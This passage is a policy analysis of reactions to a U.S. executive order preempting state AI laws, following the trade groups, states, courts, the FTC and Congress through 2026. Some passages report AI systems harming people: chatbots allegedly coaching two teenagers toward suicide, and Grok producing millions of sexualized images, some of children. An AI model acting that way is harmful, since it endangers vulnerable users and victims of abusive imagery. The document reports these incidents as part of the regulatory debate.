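Many advocates feared the order would remove protections and put nothing in their place. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology products, warned of "a vacuum for accountability" in *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*. It cited two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, whom it said chatbots had coached toward suicide. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said the policy displaced states from "their critical role" in keeping AI safe and nondiscriminatory, Hendrix reported. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), Ben Winters accused Trump of trying to "punish and intimidate" state lawmakers.

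This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order will fail in court. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made both in one press release, *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*, which said the order "threatens to nullify dozens of laws" and also called it "mostly bluster". Because state laws stay in force in the meantime, a weak order would create a gap only by frightening legislators. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit concerned with child safety and AI risks, predicted this in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), where he said he expected a huge "chilling effect" even if courts overturned everything in the order.

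Some critics exaggerated the order's reach. Liana Keesing of Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against money in politics, called it "a federal moratorium" (Bedayn, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*). Sacks correctly said it was neither a moratorium nor an amnesty.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy think tank, made a more moderate case in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. He called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and agreed that differing state privacy laws already burden small companies. But he saw little evidence that state laws had slowed AI development, and he objected to attacking them before a federal law was ready. He noted that Congress has worked on a general privacy law for more than 20 years without passing one. The order's timetable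 supports his objection, since Trump set a deadline for the Task Force but none for the recommendation to Congress.

The trade groups answered that Congress should pass a national law soon. This does not address Mehta's point, because none of them asked the administration to delay its lawsuits until Congress acted. In EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), Caitriona Fitzgerald instead proposed floor preemption, in which federal law sets a strong minimum that states can exceed. That would close the gap in protection, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

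### Favors to donors

California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, said that Trump and Sacks "aren't making policy — they're running a con". His office's statement, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates but identified no payment or promise connected with the order. Most of the statement is about California's AI industry and the state laws at risk, which include rules on child safety, sexual deepfakes and robocalls.

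Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said that large technology companies had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. He added that they had donated to Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom, and that a major technology investor, meaning Sacks, was directing AI policy.

The donations and the months of lobbying before the order are good evidence that the industry had access and used it, but they don't show that Trump signed the order in exchange for donations. The $1.1 billion covers every issue the companies care about. Trump had also favored light regulation of AI since his first week back in office, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, so he could have signed this order out of conviction, gratitude or both.

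None of the trade groups answered the charge directly in their statements on the order, though several did so indirectly by presenting small businesses as the main victims of state laws. Weissman said there was "zero evidence" that state rules impede innovation. That goes too far, because the Chamber's survey of small businesses is some evidence, although it measured their worries and plans. Newsom's office offered a better counterexample in California, which regulates AI more than most states and is home to 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies. This is still limited evidence, because many of them settled there before the state passed its main AI laws.

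### The states' own objections

Five national associations representing state legislatures, state governments, cities, mayors and state chief information officers (NASCIO) responded together on 19 December. In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), they complained that the order overlooked years of bipartisan work and created uncertainty about federal money. They asked Trump to reconsider and to set up a working group with states and cities to build "a strong, unified framework". The associations therefore shared the trade groups' stated aim of national consistency but disagreed with them about who should write the rules.

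A letter from 36 attorneys general, often cited alongside this statement, came earlier and opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The attorneys general sent it to congressional leaders on 25 November, while the order was still a draft. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and those from New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the effort (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*, 2025). The letter is good evidence that officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers, but it does not address the lawsuits and funding conditions that Trump chose two weeks later.

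Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not sign the letter but warned Congress that his state would sue if Trump signed the draft order, Bedayn reported. After the signing, Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, said of the administration, "we will see them in court", according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a bill to repeal the order.

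Some critics also invoked the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. This adds little to the argument, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and most critics who cited the amendment accepted that Congress could set national AI rules.

The main reply to the states comes from the Chamber, which complains that one large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Congress before the order that states then stop being laboratories for policy (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). This is also a states' rights argument, made on behalf of the other states. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier went further and told the House Judiciary Committee that federal inaction on a national issue cannot permit states to act. *Ross*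 supports the opposite view, because Congress had set no national standard for pig pens and California was free to set its own for pork sold there.

### Republicans before and after the signing

Many of the best-known Republican criticisms were made before the order. The table gives the date of each one and what the person was reacting to.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Reacting to | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
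| 27 June | Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors | Moratorium | Wanted it removed from the budget bill |
| November | Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia | Draft order | "Federalism must be preserved" |
| Early December | Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri | Preemption in the defense bill | "A terrible provision" |
| 8 December | Florida governor Ron DeSantis | Trump's announcement | Only Congress could preempt state laws |
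| 11 December, before the signing | Utah governor Spencer Cox | Expected order | Wanted one "focused on human flourishing" |
| 11 December | Senator Ted Cruz of Texas | Signed order | Stood beside Trump at the signing |
| 12 December | Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee | Signed order | "President Trump is right" |
| 12 December | Utah state representative Doug Fiefia | Signed order | "An overreaching act" |
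| 15 December | DeSantis | Signed order | Florida still has "a right to do this" |

PYMNTS reported Greene's comment, and Axios' *Exclusive: Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) covered the governors' letter. Sanders later called the removal of the moratorium "a monumental win", according to the Office of the Governor of Arkansas, but she does not appear to have commented on the order in December.

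Republican critics in Congress became quieter after Trump signed the order. The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* reported that by the next afternoon no Republican member who was wary of AI had condemned it. The silent members included Hawley, Greene, Senator Ron Johnson, and Representatives Chip Roy and Thomas Massie. One day is a short time, but Everett (2025) reported in *AI regulation delays plague Congress* that Hawley had told Semafor that same week, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium". Blackburn supported the order. She had broken the moratorium deal over protections for children and artists, and the order gave her a chance to help write a federal law that included them.

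State officials criticized the order more freely. Fiefia told KSL that he supports a national framework but wants Congress to write it, without threats to state funding (KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). DeSantis was less concerned, saying in Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order* that an executive order "can't block states" and that his own proposals, many of them about children, resembled what the administration was "encouraging states to do". The order exempts such laws from the recommendation to Congress but doesn't encourage them.

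Trump's populist allies outside government were angrier. They had offered the White House two alternative drafts that week without success, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks "completely misleads the President on preemption". Jipping and Malcolm took a middle position. They considered a national framework "possible, even laudable", but said the order's effect on the states would depend on how officials defined words such as "onerous". Democrats were also divided. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported the moratorium, News From The States reported.

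### The Security Industry Association's replies

Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association answered two of these criticisms in his email to Governing. He wrote that the order targets broad state laws, not narrow ones, and that the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium is a poor measure of support for preemption.

Some of the evidence supports him on broad laws. In section 1, Trump promises to check the "most onerous and excessive" laws, and his only example, Colorado's, covered many industries. Sacks said the administration would not challenge every state AI law. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, also thought Trump had in mind states that regulate the models themselves, and expected Utah to remain free to regulate how businesses use AI with consumers (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*).

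But the order's operative sections don't distinguish between broad and narrow laws. The test for lawsuits and grant conditions is whether a law conflicts with the order's policy, and Commerce must list laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosure even if they apply to only a few companies. Parker is therefore predicting how officials will use their discretion.

Their early conduct did not support it. In Utah, a bill on the risks from leading AI laboratories failed after the White House sent legislators a memo against it, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The bill was narrow in that it covered few companies, although its supporters hoped for large effects. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, said the memo caused enough confusion "to doom it". Fifty Republican state lawmakers then wrote to Trump that they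 were "deeply concerned" about pressure on Utah and other states. The administration was willing to oppose a bill much narrower than Colorado's law, although the memo was not one of the order's formal measures and the Commerce evaluation covers only existing laws.

Parker's argument about the vote is stronger. The senators were deciding whether to keep one troubled provision in a budget bill, which then passed without it. Even the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes the moratorium's failure to "serious drafting flaws and procedural issues". In their letter, the 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium (Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues) endorsed the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance".

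However, preemption also failed in the defense bill, which is not subject to the Senate's budget rules. Everett reported that it failed there because Republicans were divided, which suggests that drafting and procedure were not the only obstacles. Critics overstate the 99–1 vote when they cite it as near-unanimous opposition to preemption, but Parker has no vote in favor of preemption to cite.

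## What the trade groups said and did as the order was carried out in 2026

Federal agencies carried out only part of the order in 2026, much of it late. The Justice Department joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and supported another, but by late June the Commerce Department had still not published its list of onerous laws. The trade groups kept praising Trump's aim of a single national policy. But when the FTC asked for comments on its part of the order, two of them said its legal theory would not do enough to protect companies from state laws.

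### What became of each task

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January | The Justice Department set it up on 9 January |
| Commerce evaluation | 11 March | Still unpublished on 22 June |
| BEAD notice | 11 March | Still unpublished on 22 June |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | The FTC published a proposal on 1 July |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce evaluation | The chairman promised to open it, but the 90 days had not begun by 22 June |
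| Conditions on other grants | None | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | The White House published it on 20 March |

The Task Force had to start without the Commerce evaluation, which S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) had expected to serve as its road map. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the absence of the evaluation and the other documents due in March raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could act against the states. Two months later, the Washington Legal Foundation found that the evaluation and the BEAD notice were still missing. At the end of July, NetChoice was asking the government to identify conflicting state laws in public lists, so Commerce had probably not produced its list by then.

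The broadband threat was also held up by a delay that affected every state. The agency that runs BEAD for Commerce had planned to issue guidance in mid-March on how states could use their non-deployment funds. On 6 March it said it needed more time to review public comments, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. While states waited for the guidance, those with AI laws were no worse off than the others. On 10 March, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) wrote that they feared the guidance would depart from the law that created the program.

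The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to open the proceeding on a federal disclosure standard (Roy (2025), in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). In a related inquiry, the FCC had already asked in September 2025 whether state and local limits on AI were hindering the building of telephone and internet networks. Industry commenters urged it to preempt such limits under Section 253 of the Communications Act, PYMNTS reported. That section overrides state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services.

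State attorneys general, led by Colorado's Phil Weiser, told the FCC to drop the idea of preempting state AI laws, while trade groups supported the inquiry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. The trade groups were now backing preemption by an agency, which none of them had specifically endorsed in their December statements. But Section 253 could at most reach AI laws that hinder telecommunications, and a law on hiring software or therapy chatbots has no obvious connection to telecommunications.

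### Colorado and Minnesota in court

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department did not immediately tell reporters whether the case was part of the Task Force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent their products from having unintended unequal effects by race or sex, but it exempted AI that companies used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The department said the state was therefore pushing companies to treat people differently because of their race or sex. This argument falls under the order's catch-all ground, that a law is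 "otherwise unlawful", and does not rely on preemption or the interstate commerce clause. Most critics of the order had not discussed the theory the administration used first.

No court ruled on the Colorado law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement on 27 April, but only after xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case. They pointed out that the legislature might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The pause was therefore partly Colorado's own choice, and it is little evidence of whether the law was constitutional.

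The replacement law Governor Polis signed in May dropped the duty the department had attacked, so the administration got much of what it wanted without winning the lawsuit. The suit may have sped up the change, but the legislature had already postponed the original law once, and Polis had supported the federal moratorium. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI's suit was still open in October and enforcement was still suspended, while Weiser's office prepared rules for the new law.

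The second case was in Minnesota, which had banned "nudification" technology, meaning AI that turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. The ban passed almost unanimously, took effect on 1 August and carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged it in late July as a violation of the First Amendment. In August the Justice Department cited the December order in a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part was broader than the federal one, so the ban could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

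The example points to a possible flaw in the ban's wording, but the department's support for xAI is hard to reconcile with the administration's assurances. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and Pfefferkorn had predicted that officials would avoid such fights for political reasons. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. However, Minnesota's ban also protects adults, so it is not purely a child safety law, and the department commented on the case but did not itself sue the state.

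xAI has lost so far. The judge refused to block the ban on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. As in Colorado, the free speech question remains undecided.

xAI is a member of NetChoice, so the trade group had a direct interest in both disputes. NetChoice later quoted xAI's Colorado complaint approvingly in its comments to the FTC, as an example of state officials imposing their own values on AI developers.

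### The FTC proposal

The FTC published its proposal 16 weeks after the deadline, by a vote of 2–0, and took comments until 31 July. It does not appear to have issued a final version. The FTC (2026) adopts the order's theory of deception and calls a state law that requires distorted outputs "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the agency used as its example.

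The proposal threatens companies more directly than states. It could create a new rule for AI companies, although the order that led to it was meant to reduce such rules. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, to pursue AI companies whose systems serve undisclosed objectives instead of what users request or reasonably expect.

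NetChoice (2026) called the proposal "a commendable step", and then took much of it apart. In December it had written that the order "would preempt" state rules. Now it told the FTC that "non-binding guidance cannot substitute for true legal preemption". It gave several reasons:

- The statement would lack the force of law, so it could not bind courts or state attorneys general.
- Congress put no express preemption provision in Section 5.
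- Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's own view of its powers.
- The Justice Department itself had relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments in Colorado and made no preemption argument there.

NetChoice warned that if a company relied on the statement, the FTC might investigate it for doing what a state requires, while the state could still punish it for refusing. Bullock and other critics had made much the same argument against the FTC theory before the agency published anything.

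NetChoice therefore asked for a safe harbor, a guarantee that the FTC would not pursue companies for following state law in good faith and disclosing that they do so. It reasoned that consumers in a state with a public rule expect companies to obey it, so a company that obeys does not deceive them. The argument is sensible, but it undermines the preemption theory that the order directed the FTC to develop. If following the state law deceives nobody, a company can obey both the state and the FTC, so there is no conflict that would override the state law.

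The Consumer Technology Association (2026) similarly called the proposal's implied preemption "insufficient" and expected courts to spend years interpreting it while uncertainty held back investment. It asked Congress to expressly preempt state AI laws, with the exceptions recommended in the White House framework.

Both groups also objected to the FTC's idea of accuracy. The Consumer Technology Association pointed out that a chatbot could truthfully tell a user that bleach and ammonia can be combined, but a responsible one would warn that this produces toxic gas. Both groups wanted the FTC to protect safety measures like this warning. They also wanted it to distinguish between a model's developer and the business that builds a product on the model, since the developer may not know what the product's users see or expect.

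NetChoice made the same free speech argument to the FTC that it makes against the states. It argued that judging a model's "ideological objectives" would require the government to police editorial choices, and that the First Amendment limits federal agencies as strictly as it limits states. It warned the FTC not to become a "51st jurisdiction". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization that usually opposes preemption of state AI laws, also told the FTC that the statement would violate the First Amendment and could not displace state law (EFF, 2026). The two groups differed mainly in what they asked for. EFF wanted the FTC to withdraw the proposal, while NetChoice wanted it rewritten and followed by a report urging Congress to preempt state laws.

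These comments are better evidence of the groups' views than their short December statements, because the groups had to address a specific legal theory. They show that at least two groups that had praised the order doubted that one of its main mechanisms would work.

### The White House framework and the order on model testing

The groups responded much more warmly to the legislative recommendations. The White House framework of 20 March asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with a national standard and to pass measures on child safety, intellectual property and free speech. Neil Bradley, executive vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, applauded Trump for "a vision for a single national AI framework" and promised to work with both parties in Congress (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). NetChoice praised the framework as a plan that "understands what is at stake", according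 to MLex's *NetChoice says Trump's AI framework will help US 'win the future'*.

CCIA apparently had not commented on the order in December, but it did respond to the framework. Its president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underlined the urgency of American leadership in AI. He added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA's members want uniform rules, but a uniform law could also be strict. Since the framework is addressed to Congress, Schruers was probably warning about federal rules as well as state ones.

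The groups differed more openly in June, when Trump signed another executive order, on AI and security. The order creates a voluntary framework for the government to evaluate frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. CCIA welcomed the voluntary approach and the order's protections for confidential information and intellectual property. On the day of the signing, NetChoice said it expected a light touch from Trump but feared the framework "will not remain voluntary" under later presidents. Patrick Hedger, who had warmly praised the December order, recalled that earlier administrations had pressured social media companies for partisan ends.

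CCIA judged the order's terms as written, while NetChoice considered how a less friendly president might use them. NetChoice's concern is reasonable, because a company may find it hard to decline a "voluntary" test by a government that also regulates it and buys its products. The December order also depends on who is president, since Trump's successor could revoke it or give the Task Force different priorities. NetChoice had not mentioned that risk in December. In June it called for an act of Congress, the same remedy it had proposed for the patchwork of state laws.

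### Lobbying in the states

State legislatures were still considering AI bills in 2026, more than 1,500 of them by Goodwin's count. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in June that the number introduced had already passed the previous year's. Some of the sponsors were Republicans. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, lawmakers were moving from broad laws toward more targeted ones because governors had vetoed or derailed earlier attempts. The shift might please the trade groups, but the report does not attribute it to the order.

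In Illinois, legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of large advanced models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. California and New York had required safety protocols but not an audit. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat.

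With no federal law to stop state AI bills, the trade groups had to oppose them one at a time. CCIA, for example, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March. On 7 May, after the bill had passed, CCIA's Kyle Sepe asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it and warned that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported.

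Some of Connecticut's requirements took effect on 1 October. Employers there must now say in advance notices of mass layoffs whether AI played a part, according to Mills. This adds to a national company's paperwork but does not conflict with any other state's law, because the company can include the statement only in its Connecticut notices. Other parts of the law may cost more to follow.

CCIA lost in Connecticut despite the order's threats, which suggests that the threats did little to help lobbyists in a state whose leaders were determined to regulate. Direct pressure could work better in a Republican state, as it did in Utah, where a White House memo helped defeat a bill.

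### Congress moves from a ban to a floor

The trade groups had asked Congress for a law since December, and in June a version of it seemed possible. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would have barred states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban was much shorter than the 10-year moratorium, and its wording suggests a focus on laws about building models more than laws about using them. Leading members of both parties still criticized it severely.

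Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a different bargain in the Senate. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that Marsha Blackburn was preparing a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized AI copies of their voice and likeness. The deal would have given Blackburn the protections for children and artists she had wanted in 2025.

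The trade was hard for some trade groups to accept. NetChoice has long opposed the Kids Online Safety Act and has sued several states over age verification laws. CCIA has also lobbied against details of state online safety rules, for instance asking Vermont to give companies more time to comply with its design rules for services that children use. An AI developer without a social media business might gladly accept the trade, but for an internet company it could replace one set of burdens with another. The Chamber would have less to lose because its members come from every industry.

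Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training projects reach. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting.

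Even in that form, the bill would have left most state AI laws in place, including rules like Connecticut's on layoff notices and most laws on therapy chatbots, deepfakes or hiring software. The small businesses that the trade groups presented as the main victims of state regulation would have gained very little, and most of the benefit would have gone to the largest developers.

That may explain why the trade groups were not prominent among its supporters. CCIA was not one of the nine organizations whose praise Trahan's office published on 28 July. Three days later, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association urged Congress, in their FTC comments, to preempt state AI laws. Neither mentioned the FRONTIER Act, which is weak evidence that they opposed it, since they were writing to the FTC about something else. But both asked for a much broader law than the one the House had just received.

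The bill then moved further from what they wanted. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that changes the clause on state laws to floor preemption. Under that clause, if Illinois required stricter audits than Congress, developers would have to meet Illinois's standard. The revision would not create the single national standard that Schruers was due to defend at a conference in Washington on 1 December.

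Trahan made the change about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the agenda, which makes preemption without strong federal rules much less likely. But they lack the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto, so a floor would need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature.

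The elections also strengthened the states' side of the dispute. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues expect that states may now move faster than Congress, which would give CCIA and the other groups more bills to fight one by one.
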